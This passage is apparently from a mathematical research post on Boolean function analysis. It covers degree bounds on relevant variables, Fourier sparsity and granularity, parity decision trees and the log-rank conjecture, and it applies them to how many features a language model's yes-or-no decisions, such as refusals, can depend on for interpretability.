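An explanation of a single prompt is closer to a certificate than to a list of all relevant features, because the researcher already knows the output and looks for the features that produced it. The same is true of many circuits. Suppose a model has ten components, any one of which is enough for the correct answer. A circuit with one component reproduces the behaviour when the other nine are off and is a certificate, but all ten are relevant.

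A circuit may not even be a certificate. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a model takes the parity of the outputs of six components that compute simple functions of two inputs. The first component alone reproduces the model's output, and so do the second and fourth together. But if we add only the second component to the first, the output becomes wrong. A circuit that works when everything else is off is guaranteed to be a certificate only if restoring other components can never break it.

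A collection of short per-prompt explanations therefore does not show that a behaviour has a small junta. If we explained the address function with 20 address bits on 1,000 random inputs, each explanation would list 21 variables. Together they would list about 1,020, or 0.1 percent of the relevant variables. Checking whether the combined list stops growing is more informative. Here it would keep growing, because almost every new input would add another data bit. The address function is still easy to understand despite its million relevant variables, because one simple rule determines which data bit matters on each input.

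## Two-valued functions of low degree depend on few variables

For each degree, there is a limit on how many variables a two-valued function can depend on. A function of degree 2 depends on at most four variables, and one of degree 3 on at most ten. The limit can be large: the address function with 20 address bits has degree 21 and depends on more than a million variables. The sum x1 + ... + xn has degree 1 and depends on all n variables, which is possible because it takes n + 1 values instead of two.

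So the choice between degree and junta size depends first on whether the output is a decision or a score. For a decision, such as whether a model refuses a request, low degree already implies that few features matter and few interactions exist, but for a score it implies neither.

### The 1994 theorem and its proof

Nisan and Szegedy (1994) showed in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials* that a two-valued function of low degree has few relevant variables. In the theorem's usual form, a two-valued function of degree d ≥ 1 has at most d·2^(d−1) relevant variables. With outputs −1 and +1, the proof compares an upper limit on the total influence with a lower limit on the influence of each relevant variable.

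**Total influence is at most d.** It is the sum of |S|·c(S)² over all groups S. Every group with a nonzero coefficient has at most d members, so this sum is at most d times the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 by Parseval's identity.

**The change in output from flipping a variable is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1.** For a variable i, let D(x) be half the difference between the outputs with i on and with i off. The subtraction cancels every term without xᵢ and removes the factor xᵢ from the rest. If i is relevant, D is not zero everywhere.

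**A nonzero polynomial of degree at most m is nonzero on at least 2^(−m) of all inputs.** We prove this by induction on the number of variables. With no variables, the polynomial is a nonzero constant. Otherwise we pick a variable y and write the polynomial as y·g + h, where g and h don't contain y. It equals h + g on the half of the inputs where y = 1, and h − g on the half where y = −1.

- If neither h + g nor h − g is zero everywhere, the induction hypothesis applies to both. Each is nonzero on at least 2^(−m) of its half, so the whole polynomial is nonzero on at least 2^(−m) of all inputs.
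- If h + g is zero everywhere, then h = −g, and the polynomial equals −2g where y = −1. Since g has degree at most m − 1, it is nonzero on at least 2^(1−m) of that half, which is 2^(−m) of all inputs. The case where h − g is zero everywhere works the same way.

**Each relevant variable has influence at least 2^(1−d).** The outputs are −1 and +1, so D is always −1, 0 or +1. The influence is the average of D², so it equals the share of inputs on which D is nonzero. By the previous step with m = d − 1, that share is at least 2^(1−d).

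If R variables are relevant, then R·2^(1−d) ≤ d, so R ≤ d·2^(d−1). Nisan and Szegedy's printed proof bounds the degree of D by d, which gives R ≤ d·2^d. Using d − 1 instead halves the bound on R, and later papers credit them with this smaller bound.

For the address function with ten address bits, the argument's lower bound on each variable's influence is exact, but its upper bound on total influence is loose. Each data bit has influence 1/1,024, the smallest value the theorem allows at degree 11. But the theorem permits 11,264 relevant variables, about eleven times as many as the function has, because the total influence is 6 rather than the maximum of 11, and the ten address bits account for 5 of that.

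### The step that fails for real outputs

Let f = (x1 + ... + xn)/√n. It has degree 1, and its squared coefficients add up to 1, so its total influence is 1, as for a two-valued function of degree 1. Flipping any variable gives D = 1/√n on every input, which is nonzero, as the step about polynomials requires.

The last step of the proof fails here. For a two-valued function, a nonzero D has size 1, so a variable whose D is often nonzero has a large influence. Here D² is 1/n, so all n variables can have influence 1/n without the total exceeding 1, however large n is. With a million features, flipping one changes the output by 0.002, although the output can range from −1,000 to 1,000.

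By the theorem, a two-valued function of degree 1 depends on at most one variable. A weighted sum of two or more features with nonzero weights takes at least three values, so a decision can't equal such a sum. It can only be a *threshold* on one, and thresholds usually have much higher degree.

### Every two-valued function of degree 2

Only five kinds of two-valued function have degree 2, if we ignore irrelevant variables and treat functions as the same when they differ only in the order of the variables or in which state counts as "on". Mogilnykh and Valyuzhenich (2026), in *Boolean functions and completely regular codes of bounded degree*, list them:

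| What the function checks or returns | Relevant variables |
|---|---|
| Whether two features agree | 2 |
| Whether two features are both on | 2 |
| Whether three features all agree | 3 |
| The value of one of two features, chosen by a third | 3 |
| Whether four features, read in order, change value at most once | 4 |

So if a yes-or-no behaviour involves no interaction larger than a pair, it is constant, copies or reverses one feature, or is one of these five. Anyone who reports that a decision depends on 50 features through pairwise interactions alone has either missed larger interactions or described an underlying score rather than the decision itself.

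### Closing the gap between d·2^(d−1) and 2^d

A decision tree of depth d that reads a different variable at every branch point has degree d and 2^d − 1 relevant variables. The 1994 bound is about d/2 times that number. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor of d by proving that a function of degree d has at most 6.614·2^d relevant variables.

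The proof replaces influence with a different weight. If the largest term containing variable i has e variables, then i has weight 2^(−e). In a function of degree d, every relevant variable has weight at least 2^(−d), so if the total weight is W, there are at most W·2^d relevant variables. It remains to show that W is bounded by a constant that does not depend on d.

Fixing another variable j to on or off gives two functions, and the average weight of i in them is at least its original weight. If some largest term containing i lacks j, that term remains in both functions and the weight of i stays the same. Otherwise every largest term containing i also contains j, so fixing j removes at least one variable from each of them. The weight of i then at least doubles in any resulting function where i is still relevant, and i remains relevant in at least one.

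Chiarelli and colleagues then fix a set of variables that meets every term of size d. Every function that results has degree at most d − 1. Each fixed variable had weight 2^(−d), so if W(d) is the largest possible total weight at degree d and the set has h members,

W(d) ≤ h·2^(−d) + W(d − 1).

We find a small set by collecting terms of size d that share no variables until we can't add another. The variables in the collected terms together meet every term of size d. Each collected term contains a group of variables that changes the output when flipped. A function of degree d can have at most d² such non-overlapping groups at any input, so we collect at most d² terms, each with d variables, and h is at most d³. Summing d³/2^d over all degrees gives a bound of 26. The influence argument gives a better bound for degrees up to 11, W(d) ≤ d/2. Using it reduces the total to 6.614, which is 5.5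 for degrees up to 11 plus 1.114 for higher degrees.

*A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) lowered the constant to 4.416 by tracking how many of these separate groups remain after variables are fixed, and computing tighter limits on their number for degrees up to 14. The later paper fixes only the d variables of a single largest term. This may not lower the degree, but it always uses up at least one of a limited number of groups. This change alone leaves the constant at 4.416. Wellens lowered it to 4.394 by also proving that no input can have more than √(2/3)·d² + 1 such groups, which for large d is about 18 percent below the earlier limit of d². For monotone functions, whose output never falls when a feature turns on, the constant is 1.325.

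From below, Chiarelli and colleagues improved on the decision tree by using two variables, s and t, to choose between two copies of a smaller function F:

½(s + t)·F(x) + ½(s − t)·F(y).

When s and t agree, the output is s·F(x), and when they differ it is s·F(y). Each step raises the degree by one and takes the number of variables from n to 2n + 2. Starting from a single variable, the number of variables grows as 1, 4, 10, 22, and in general is 3·2^(d−1) − 2 at degree d.

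| Degree d | Construction | d·2^(d−1) | 6.614·2^d | 4.394·2^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 26 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 52 | 35 |
| 5 | 46 | 80 | 211 | 140 |
| 9 | 766 | 2,304 | 3,386 | 2,249 |
| 10 | 1,534 | 5,120 | 6,772 | 4,499 |

The 1994 bound is tighter than 4.394·2^d up to degree 8, and tighter than 6.614·2^d up to degree 13. Wellens's 2019 paper also gives separate constants for small degrees, which lower the limits to 1,008 variables at degree 8, 2,097 at degree 9 and 4,303 at degree 10. The construction is the best possible at degrees 2 and 3. For large degrees, the true constant lies between 1.5 and 4.394. Mogilnykh and Valyuzhenich still gave 4.394 as the best upper bound in November 2026.

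Cryptographers found much of this independently. They look for functions whose output is statistically independent of every small group of inputs, which means that the coefficients on all small groups are zero. Multiplying such a function by the parity of all n variables moves each coefficient from a group to its complement, so the result has low degree. This translation turns a theorem by Tarannikov, Korolev and Botev, in *Autocorrelation Coefficients and Correlation Immunity of Boolean Functions*, into the d·2^(d−1) bound. They also mention functions with 3·2^(d−1) − 2 variables.

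### What the theorem implies for a decision

Nisan and Szegedy stated their result in the other direction, that a two-valued function which depends on n variables has degree at least log₂(n) minus a term of order log log n. If a model's refusals depend on 1,000 features, the decision has degree at least 8, because a function of degree 7 can depend on at most 448. If they depend on all 11.7 million features that were active in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, the degree is at least 22. In either case, a search up to triples would be incomplete, no matter how simple the score behind the decision is.

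A known limit on the degree, like a known limit on junta size, would make it much easier to show that features are irrelevant. In a two-valued function of degree at most 10, every relevant variable has an influence of at least 1/512. So if a proposed list omits a relevant feature, redrawing everything outside the list changes the output with probability at least 1/1,024. If 3,067 such tests produce no change, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the list is complete, even if the dictionary has 34 million features.

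The limit on the degree is harder to obtain. Bshouty and Haddad (2026), in *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold*, give a test for whether a two-valued function has degree at most d. It usually accepts a function that does, and usually rejects one that differs from every such function on at least a share ε of inputs. The test needs about 4^d queries, up to factors polynomial in d, plus a constant times 1/ε, regardless of the number of features. It divides the features at random into blocks, so that each block probably contains at most one influential feature, and then treats each block as a single variable. Like other random tests, it would almost certainly accept an AND of thirty features at any practical ε. Random testing can show that a function is probably close to degree 10, but I don't see how it alone could then show that every relevant feature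 has influence at least 1/512.

Low degree also limits decision tree depth, which is the number of features we have to read on the worst input. Nisan and Szegedy proved that a two-valued function of degree d has depth at most 16·d^8, and Wellens cites a later result by Midrijanis that lowers this to d^3. For degree 10, we therefore read at most 1,000 features on any one input, although some functions of degree 10 depend on 1,534. Depth can still exceed degree. The function that checks whether three features all agree has degree 2, but a tree must read all three when the first two agree.

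Nisan and Szegedy also left open a question, which they credit to Lance Fortnow, about whether a ratio of two polynomials could represent a two-valued function with a much lower degree than a single polynomial. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) showed that the saving is at most polynomial. A two-valued function represented by a ratio of degree d still has at most on the order of d⁴·4^d relevant variables.

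### Low degree also forces sparsity

A two-valued function of degree d has at most 4^(d−1) nonzero Fourier coefficients. To prove this, we first write the function with outputs 0 and 1 and call it g. Every weight in the product expansion of g is an integer, because it is a sum of outputs with plus and minus signs. Each product is an AND of at most d features, and an AND of m features expands into parities with coefficients 1/2^m, so every Fourier coefficient of g is a multiple of 1/2^d.

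The version with outputs −1 and +1 is 2g − 1, so its coefficients are multiples of 2^(1−d). The square of each nonzero coefficient is therefore at least 4^(1−d). The squares add up to 1 by Parseval's identity, so at most 4^(d−1) coefficients are nonzero.

The address function with k address bits has degree k + 1 and 4^k nonzero coefficients, so it reaches this limit. Chiarelli and colleagues' construction also reaches it. Majority of three has four nonzero coefficients, while the limit for degree 3 is 16.

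This bound is much tighter than the one from counting the possible groups. Ten variables have 176 groups of at most three, but a two-valued function of degree 3 can use at most 16 of them. The limit is 256 terms at degree 5, which is few enough for a person to read, and 1,048,576 at degree 11.

The proof again relies on the outputs being whole numbers, which keeps the nonzero coefficients from becoming arbitrarily small. Because the squares of the coefficients have a fixed sum, this limits how many can be nonzero. Without whole-number outputs, the coefficients can keep shrinking as variables are added, as in (x1 + ... + xn)/√n, where each coefficient is 1/√n.

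### Outputs with more than two values

A model's scores on a computer have finitely many possible values, so we might hope to apply the theorem to them too. *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2017) shows that a function *f* of degree *d* with finitely many possible outputs is a junta, with a size limit that depends only on *d* and the set of outputs. The proof uses an indicator function for each possible output *v*, equal to 1 when *f* = *v* and 0 otherwise. This indicator is the product of (*f* − *w*)/(*v* − *w*) over the other possible outputs *w*. If *f* has *a* possible outputs, the product has *a* − 1 factors of degree *d*, so the indicator has degree at most (*a* − 1)*d*. The theorem applies to the indicator because it is two-valued.

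For example, x1 + x2 has degree 1 and three possible outputs, −2, 0 and 2. The indicator of the output 0 is ½ − ½x1x2, which has degree 2, equal to the upper bound (3 − 1)·1.

The resulting limit is useless for a function with many output values. If a score has 256 levels and degree 2, each indicator can have degree 510, and 4.394·2^510 is more than 10^154.

The influence argument gives a much better limit when the levels are equally spaced. This is a derivation from the 1994 proof rather than a result quoted from a paper. Let neighbouring levels be a distance g apart. All outputs lie in a range of length (a − 1)g, so the variance is at most (a − 1)²g²/4, and the total influence is at most d times that. Flipping a relevant variable changes the output on at least 2^(1−d) of inputs. Each such change is at least g, so half the difference is at least g/2, and the variable's influence is at least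 2^(1−d)·g²/4. Dividing the total by this minimum gives

R ≤ d·2^(d−1)·(a − 1)².

For functions with two output values, this is the 1994 bound. For 256 levels and degree 2, it allows 260,100 relevant variables, which is under 1 percent of a dictionary of 34 million. From degree 8 onwards, the bound is larger than that dictionary, so it excludes nothing. The bound is also loose. At degree 1 it allows 65,025 variables, but the true maximum is 255, since each variable added to a sum adds at least one level.

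The theorem requires the *rounded* score to have low degree. Rounding a low-degree score to 256 levels usually creates large interactions, just as applying a threshold does, so rounding isn't an easy way to use this result.

### Graded inputs and missing combinations

The theorem also extends to features with more than two settings. Valyuzhenich (2026), in *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*, considers two-valued functions of variables that each have q possible values, where the degree is the largest number of different variables in one term. For q ≥ 3, such a function has at most m·q^d relevant variables, where

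m = 2q(q² + 4q + 1)/(q − 1)⁴.

The proof uses the same weights as before, with q in place of 2. For q = 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, Valyuzhenich lowers m to 2.854, 1.749, 1.263, 0.994 and 0.814 respectively. Decision trees with q branches at each question give examples with (q^d − 1)/(q − 1) relevant variables.

This partly answers the objection that real features have graded strengths. If we record each strength on a scale of 256 steps, a decision of degree 2 depends on at most 528 features, and some depend on 257. At degree 3, the upper limit is about 135,000. A finer scale weakens the guarantee quickly, and these bounds give no limit for strengths that vary continuously.

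Combinations of features that never occur are another difficulty. Mogilnykh and Valyuzhenich study the case where the number of features that are on is always even, which rules out half of all inputs. If n is at least 4d + 1, every two-valued function of degree d on the remaining inputs extends to exactly one two-valued function of degree d on all inputs, so the limit on relevant variables still applies.

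Two different parities coincide on the even half only if their groups of variables are complements of each other, which can't happen when both groups have fewer than n/2 members. So a polynomial of degree below n/2 that is zero on the even half is zero everywhere. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree d that outputs only −1 and +1 on the even half. Then f² − 1 is zero there and has degree at most 2d. If 2d < n/2, f² − 1 is zero everywhere, so f outputs only −1 and +1 on all inputs.

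With fewer variables this can fail. The function ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x4) has degree 1 and depends on four variables, but its output is −1 or +1 whenever an even number of features are on. On other inputs it is 2, 0 or −2. A researcher who sees only the half of the combinations with an even number of features on could therefore mistake a weighted sum for a decision. The combinations that text can produce in a language model are surely a far smaller and less regular set, and neither theorem covers them.

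### Functions of nearly low degree

Measurements can at best show that the terms above some degree are small. Kindler and Safra proved, in the form Dinur and colleagues give, that if a two-valued function's squared coefficients above degree d sum to a small enough ε, then the function is close to a two-valued function of degree at most d. The mean squared difference between the two is only slightly more than ε. The second function depends on a bounded number of variables, so the original agrees with a small junta on all but about ε/4 of inputs.

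An earlier theorem by Bourgain, as stated in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, gives an explicit junta size. If the squared coefficients on groups of k or more variables sum to at most ε/√k, the function differs on at most a fraction Cε of inputs, where C is a constant, from a junta whose size is exponential in k and polynomial in 1/ε.

These results assume that each feature is on half the time, and they are much weaker when features are rare. In the version of Kindler and Safra's theorem for features that are on with probability p, ε has to be well below p^(4d) for the same accuracy. With p = 0.01 and d = 2, p^(4d) is 10^(−16).

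Dinur and colleagues explain why with a simple kind of example. If 100 features are each on one time in a thousand, the number that are on is 0 about 90 percent of the time and exceeds 1 only about 0.5 percent of the time. This count almost always equals the OR of the 100 features, which is two-valued. The OR is therefore very close to a function of degree 1, but it depends equally on all 100 features, and leaving out half of them would miss about half of the cases where it is 1.

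This is consistent with the 1994 theorem, which concerns exact degree, because the OR has degree 100 for every p. For functions that are only close to low degree, when features are rare, Dinur and colleagues replace juntas with what they call sparse juntas. A sparse junta may depend on very many features, but on a random input usually only a few terms of its product expansion are nonzero. They also prove that when p is small, a two-valued function close to a sparse junta must be nearly constant, as the OR is here.

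## Two-valued functions with few Fourier coefficients

A two-valued function of low degree is always sparse, but the converse is false. The parity of n features has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but its degree is n and it depends on all n features. A refusal decision with a single nonzero coefficient could therefore depend on every feature in a dictionary of 34 million.

Sparsity does limit how many *parities* of the features a decision depends on. It also prevents either output from being very rare.

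### No function has two or three coefficients

With outputs −1 and +1, f² is 1 on every input, so when we square the Fourier expansion, everything except the constant must cancel. Multiplying x^S by x^T gives x^(S△T), where S△T is the group of features that belong to exactly one of S and T. So for every non-empty group U,

Σ c(S)·c(T) = 0, summed over all pairs of groups with S△T = U.

*On a Boolean function without bold folding in the spectrum support* derives this from a theorem by Titsworth. It means that if two groups S and T have nonzero coefficients, some other pair of groups with nonzero coefficients must have the same S△T, because otherwise nothing would cancel c(S)·c(T).

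Two groups form only one pair, so no two-valued function has exactly two nonzero coefficients. Three groups A, B and C form three pairs, but A△B, A△C and B△C are all different, since A△B = A△C would make B and C the same group. Three coefficients are therefore impossible too. (With outputs 0 and 1, parity has two coefficients, but one of them is just the constant ½.)

Four groups form six pairs. Two pairs that share a group have different symmetric differences, so each pair can cancel only with the pair formed by the other two groups. This requires A△B = C△D, so D = A△B△C. Cancellation then requires c(A)c(B) = −c(C)c(D) and c(A)c(C) = −c(B)c(D). Multiplying these equations gives c(A)² = c(D)², and the same argument works for the other coefficients. All four therefore have absolute value ½ by Parseval's identity, and the minus signs in the cancellation equations imply that an odd number of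 them are negative.

The two-way selector, which is the address function with one address bit, has this form:

½v + ½w + ½u·v − ½u·w.

The selector returns v when u is on and w when u is off. If u, v and w can be parities, every two-valued function with four coefficients is a selector, ignoring reversed signs. Let v = x^A, w = x^B and u = x^(A△C). Then u·v = x^C and u·w = x^D.

For majority of three, the formula gives a sensible rule: copy feature 1 if features 1 and 3 agree, and copy feature 2 otherwise. But in the same formula, u, v and w can each be a parity of fifty features.

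### Coefficients come in fixed steps

The granularity of a two-valued function is the smallest whole number g for which every Fourier coefficient is a multiple of 1/2^g. Tsang, Xie and Zhang (2015), in *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials*, restate a theorem by Gopalan and others that such a function with s > 1 nonzero coefficients has granularity at most ⌊log₂ s⌋ − 1.

We can prove this by flipping sets of features, as a sparse Fourier transform does. Flipping the features in a set Z reverses the sign of x^S if Z contains an odd number of members of S. Suppose we want to isolate the coefficient of a group A. A set Z separates another group S from A if flipping Z reverses the sign of exactly one of x^S and x^A. This happens when Z contains an odd number of members of S△A.

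Half of all sets Z separate a given S from A. The empty set separates nothing, so the non-empty sets separate, on average, slightly more than half of the remaining groups from A, and we can always choose a Z that separates more than half. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 2 other groups at the start, at most 2^k − 2 after one choice, and none after k choices.

We then evaluate f with every combination of these k sets flipped, reverse the sign of each output for which x^A changed sign, and average the results. The other terms cancel, leaving only c(A)·x^A. This term is therefore an average of 2^k values of ±1, so it is a multiple of 1/2^(k−1).

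For sparsity s between 4 and 7, every coefficient is a multiple of ½. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most four can be nonzero, which rules out sparsities of 5, 6 and 7. The next possible sparsity after 4 is 8, which the AND of three features has.

Tsang and colleagues also note that log₂ s always lies between g + 1 and 2g. The AND of n features reaches the lower limit. One function that reaches the upper limit divides the features into pairs and checks whether the number of pairs with both features on is odd.

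Because the coefficients are multiples of a fixed step, rounding an approximate measurement can give a coefficient's exact value. If a function has at most 100 nonzero coefficients, each is a multiple of 1/32, so an estimate with an error below 1/64 rounds to the right value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 30,000 random inputs are enough to find any one chosen coefficient with 95 percent confidence.

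The coefficient of the empty group is the average output. Since it is a multiple of 1/2^(k−1), the share of inputs with output −1 is a multiple of 1/2^k. Unless the function is constant, each output therefore occurs on at least 1/2^k of all inputs. For a decision with at most 1,000 coefficients, this share is at least 1 in 512. If 1,533 random settings produce no dangerous output, we can say with 95 percent confidence that no setting does.

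A relevant feature can't affect the output only very rarely, either. *Sub-linear Upper Bounds on Fourier dimension of Boolean Functions* (Sanyal, 2018) uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial with s terms is nonzero on at least 1/s of all inputs. Applying this to the change in output from flipping a feature shows that every relevant feature has influence at least 1/s.

These guarantees require a known upper bound on s. As with degree, random measurements can't establish one, because they would almost certainly miss an AND of thirty features, which has more than a billion nonzero coefficients.

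### Degree modulo 2

If a two-valued function outputs 0 and 1, every weight in its product expansion is a whole number. If we reduce each weight modulo 2, we get a sum of ANDs that equals the function modulo 2. The function's degree modulo 2 is the number of variables in the largest AND that remains.

In this arithmetic, parity of n features is z1 + ... + zn, or that sum plus 1, so its degree modulo 2 is 1 instead of n. The selector is w + uv + uw, which has degree 2.

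If a two-valued function has s nonzero Fourier coefficients and its degree modulo 2 is d ≥ 2, then s is at least 2^d, so d is at most log₂ s. Shengyu Zhang (2026), in *Parity Decision Trees of Depth O(4^d log ‖f̂‖_1) for Boolean Functions*, credits this bound, which has a short proof, to Bernasconi and Codenotti.

Suppose we pick one of the largest remaining ANDs, on a group T of d features, and turn off every feature outside T. This may merge Fourier terms but never adds any. The AND of T has odd weight, so by inclusion-exclusion an odd number of settings of T give output 1. Adding a parity to the function modulo 2 affects only terms of degree at most 1, so this number stays odd. The function therefore disagrees with every parity on an odd number of settings. A Fourier coefficient is zero only if the function disagrees with the corresponding parity on exactly 2^(d−1) settings, which is an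 even number, so all 2^d coefficients of the restricted function are nonzero.

So sparsity does force a low degree modulo 2, though not a low ordinary degree. The inclusion-exclusion formula also works modulo 2, so we can determine the whole function by measuring its output with each group of at most log₂ s features on. If we know that a decision about 1,000 features has at most four nonzero Fourier coefficients, 500,501 measurements are enough, even if its ordinary degree is 1,000. With 1,000 coefficients, the limit on the degree modulo 2 is 9, and the same method would take about 2.7 × 10^21 measurements.

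### How many parities matter

The Fourier dimension r of a function is the smallest number of parities whose products include every parity in its Fourier expansion. The values of those r parities determine every term of the expansion, and so the output. Sanyal also proved that no smaller set of parities can determine the output. If we replace the original variables with suitable parities of them, the function becomes an r-junta.

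For a function with four coefficients, r is 3, or 2 if one of the four groups is empty. The function that checks whether three features all agree is

−½ + ½x1x2 + ½x1x3 + ½x2x3.

It depends on three features but only two parities, because it is the AND of "1 and 2 agree" and "2 and 3 agree".

In general, r is at most s and at least log₂ s, since r parities have only 2^r products. Sanyal's 2018 paper lowered the upper limit to order s^(2/3). The proof works by fixing the value of a parity x^U, which makes the parities x^S and x^(S△U) equal or exactly opposite, so their terms merge.

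Tsang and others showed that a function with s nonzero Fourier coefficients becomes constant when we fix some set of about √s parities to suitable values. For this to happen, every non-constant term must merge with another. The same terms merge whatever values we choose for these parities, so fixing them to other values also leaves only about half as many terms.

Sanyal repeatedly applies this to the restricted function with the most terms and fixes the same parities in all the others. After i rounds, at most 4s/i different parities remain in the restricted functions. After about s^(1/3) rounds, about s^(2/3) remain, and Sanyal adds them all to the list.

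Chakraborty, Mande and colleagues (2020) report in *Tight Chang's-lemma-type bounds for Boolean functions* that a later proof by Sanyal lowered the limit to order √s·log s. The address function rules out a limit below order √s. With ten address bits, it has √s = 1,024 and r = 1,034, the same as its junta size, so using parities saves nothing. Nobody had established whether the log s factor is necessary.

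Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a tighter limit for decisions with one rare output. If the output is −1 on a share δ of inputs, r is at most of order √(sδ)·log s. For the AND of n features, which outputs −1 only when all are on, s is 2^n and δ is 1/2^n. The limit is then of order n, and the AND depends on exactly n parities.

### Parities that may have no meaning

If a decision depends on 20 known parities, a researcher can check it with a complete table, just as for a junta of 20 features, even if each parity involves half of the dictionary.

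But the table may not help anyone understand the decision. A parity of two features is easy to interpret, but it is hard to think of a concept that reverses whenever any one of fifty features changes. The list of parities also can't show that deception features play no part, because a single parity may contain all of them.

The list of parities is also not unique. Three independent parities have seven different products, counting the parities themselves, and 28 different sets of three generate the same seven. For example, we can describe majority of three using x1, x2 and x3, or using x1x2, x2x3 and x1x2x3. Choosing the parities with the fewest features would give x1, x2 and x3 here. But some functions can't be described using only parities of few features, and assuming that a function can be is close to assuming that it has low degree. So I think a short list of parities is better suited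 to checking a decision than to explaining it.

### Parity decision trees and the log-rank conjecture

A parity decision tree can test the parity of any set of features at each step, and the choice of set can depend on earlier results. It can compute the parity of 1,000 features in one step, while an ordinary decision tree needs 1,000.

A function computed by a shallow parity decision tree is sparse. A tree of depth D has at most 2^D endpoints. For each endpoint, the function that is 1 on the inputs reaching it and 0 elsewhere is a product of at most D factors of the form (1 ± x^U)/2, which expands into at most 2^D parities. The whole function therefore has at most 2^D · 2^D = 4^D nonzero coefficients, so a function with s nonzero coefficients needs a tree of depth at least ½·log₂ s.

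The log-rank conjecture for XOR functions is that a converse holds: a depth of at most some fixed polynomial in log s is always enough. The name comes from a problem about communication. Alice has an input x, Bob has an input y, and they want to know the value of f when each feature is set to xᵢyᵢ, which is the XOR of their two settings. We can put the answers in a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. Each entry is

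f(x1y1, ..., xnyn) = Σ c(S)·x^S·y^S.

The table is therefore a sum of s tables, each the product of a column and a row. Different parities are linearly independent, so the table's rank as a matrix is exactly s.

Alice and Bob must exchange at least log₂(rank) bits. In 1988, Lovász and Saks conjectured that the number of bits needed for any yes-or-no problem is at most a fixed polynomial in that logarithm. For XOR functions, each question in a parity decision tree takes two bits, because Alice sends the parity of her part and Bob replies with the combined answer. Conversely, the shallowest tree has depth at most a constant times the sixth power of the number of bits needed. The communication and tree versions of the conjecture are therefore equivalent for these functions.

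Dahiya's *Progress on the Log-Rank Conjecture* gives a third version, in which the function becomes constant when some set of parities, at most polynomially many in log s, is fixed to suitable values. Fixing the same parities to any other values roughly halves the number of terms, so repeating the step about log₂ s times produces a complete tree.

The best proven upper bound on the depth is of order √s, while some functions require depth of order (log s)^1.63. For the address function with ten address bits, √s is 1,024, log₂ s is 20 and the depth is 11. This function also shows that a shallow tree doesn't imply a short list of parities, even if the conjecture is true.

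### Approaches that failed and partial results

One strategy for proving the conjecture was to build the tree greedily, always querying the parity that merges the most terms. If one query could always merge at least a 1/polylog(s) fraction of the terms, where polylog(s) is a polynomial in log s, repeating this would give a shallow tree.

In *Refuting approaches to the log-rank conjecture for XOR functions*, Hatami, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) constructed functions for which no such question exists. They modified the address function so that each data bit corresponds to a set of addresses defined by parity conditions. They chose these sets at random, so a parity that helps narrow down one set rarely helps with others. In these functions, no single question merges more than order s^(5/6) of the s terms.

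Hatami and colleagues also disproved a conjecture by Mande and Sanyal behind a randomized approach, which chooses two groups S and T at random from the Fourier expansion and queries the parity of S△T. The conjecture was that, for some constant β > 0, this merges more than s^β terms with at least some constant probability. The counterexample is an ordinary decision tree that reads a different feature at every branch point. Its probability of merging more than m terms is only of order 1/m, apart from a small correction.

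Neither construction contradicts the log-rank conjecture. The first function has 7m address bits, and a decision tree can compute it by reading all of them and then at most one data bit. This takes at most 7m + 1 questions, while log₂ s is at least 6m. The second function has a shallow decision tree by design.

In July 2026, *On a Boolean function without bold folding in the spectrum support* gave an explicit construction in which one question can merge at most order √s terms, down from order s^(5/6) in an earlier random construction. One example has 19 address bits, 1,024 data bits and 1,048,576 nonzero coefficients. But 20 questions are enough to compute it, 19 for the address bits and one for the data bit they select.

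A poor first question doesn't rule out a good tree, because later questions may merge far more terms. The result refutes only what the paper calls the "lazy" version of the greedy argument, which assumes that the same limit on merging applies after every answer. An adaptive greedy strategy could still work.

A positive result followed in November 2026. Shengyu Zhang proved that a function whose degree modulo 2 is d ≥ 2 has a parity decision tree of depth at most

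1 + (2^(2d−1) − 5)/6 · log₂ s.

Each stage of the tree consists of questions that lower the degree modulo 2 by at least one, whatever the answers. Once the degree is 1, one more question gives the output. Earlier work by Tsang and others used the same strategy, but their bound contained the power (log s)^(d−2). Zhang's bound avoids that growth because the number of questions in each stage depends on the original s, which restrictions never increase.

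Every function of degree 2 modulo 2 needs exactly 1 + ½·log₂ s questions. A change of variables turns the function into a sum of separate products, such as y1y2 + y3y4, plus a parity. Asking for one variable from each product leaves only a parity, which takes one more question. The two-way selector has one product and s = 4, so it needs two questions.

For s = 1,048,576, Zhang's limit is 11 questions at degree 2, 91 at degree 3 and 411 at degree 4. At degree 5 it is 1,691, which is more than √s = 1,024. The limit implies the conjecture for functions whose degree modulo 2 is at most a constant times log log s, whereas earlier results required the degree to stay constant as s grew. The conjecture remains unsettled in general because the degree modulo 2 can be as large as log₂ s.

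The log-rank conjecture for all yes-or-no communication problems also remained unsolved, and *The Odd Shift is not sofic in dimensions d ≥ 3* (2026) still described it as open in November. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but no entry for log-rank. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026) showed that some problems need communication of order at least (log rank)², so any polynomial bound that holds for all problems must have degree at least 2. For functions that are sparse in the product expansion, *Quantum-Classical Equivalence for AND-Functions* (2026) cites a proof of the corresponding statement, up to a factor of log n.

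## Real-valued functions with a bounded range

Many of the numbers that researchers measure in a model lie between 0 and 1, such as a probability, its accuracy on a test, or the share of requests it refuses. These outputs can take more than two values, so the exact theorems about two-valued functions don't apply. But their fixed range rules out many functions that would be possible for an unbounded score.

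The sum (x1 + ... + xn)/√n has variance 1, but its range widens as n grows. Dividing by n instead keeps the outputs between −1 and 1, but reduces the variance to 1/n. With a million features, always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 1 for the first function and 0.000001 for the second.

Both functions have degree 1 and depend on all n variables. A bounded range therefore doesn't limit a function's exact junta size or sparsity, but it can limit how many variables or terms a good approximation needs.

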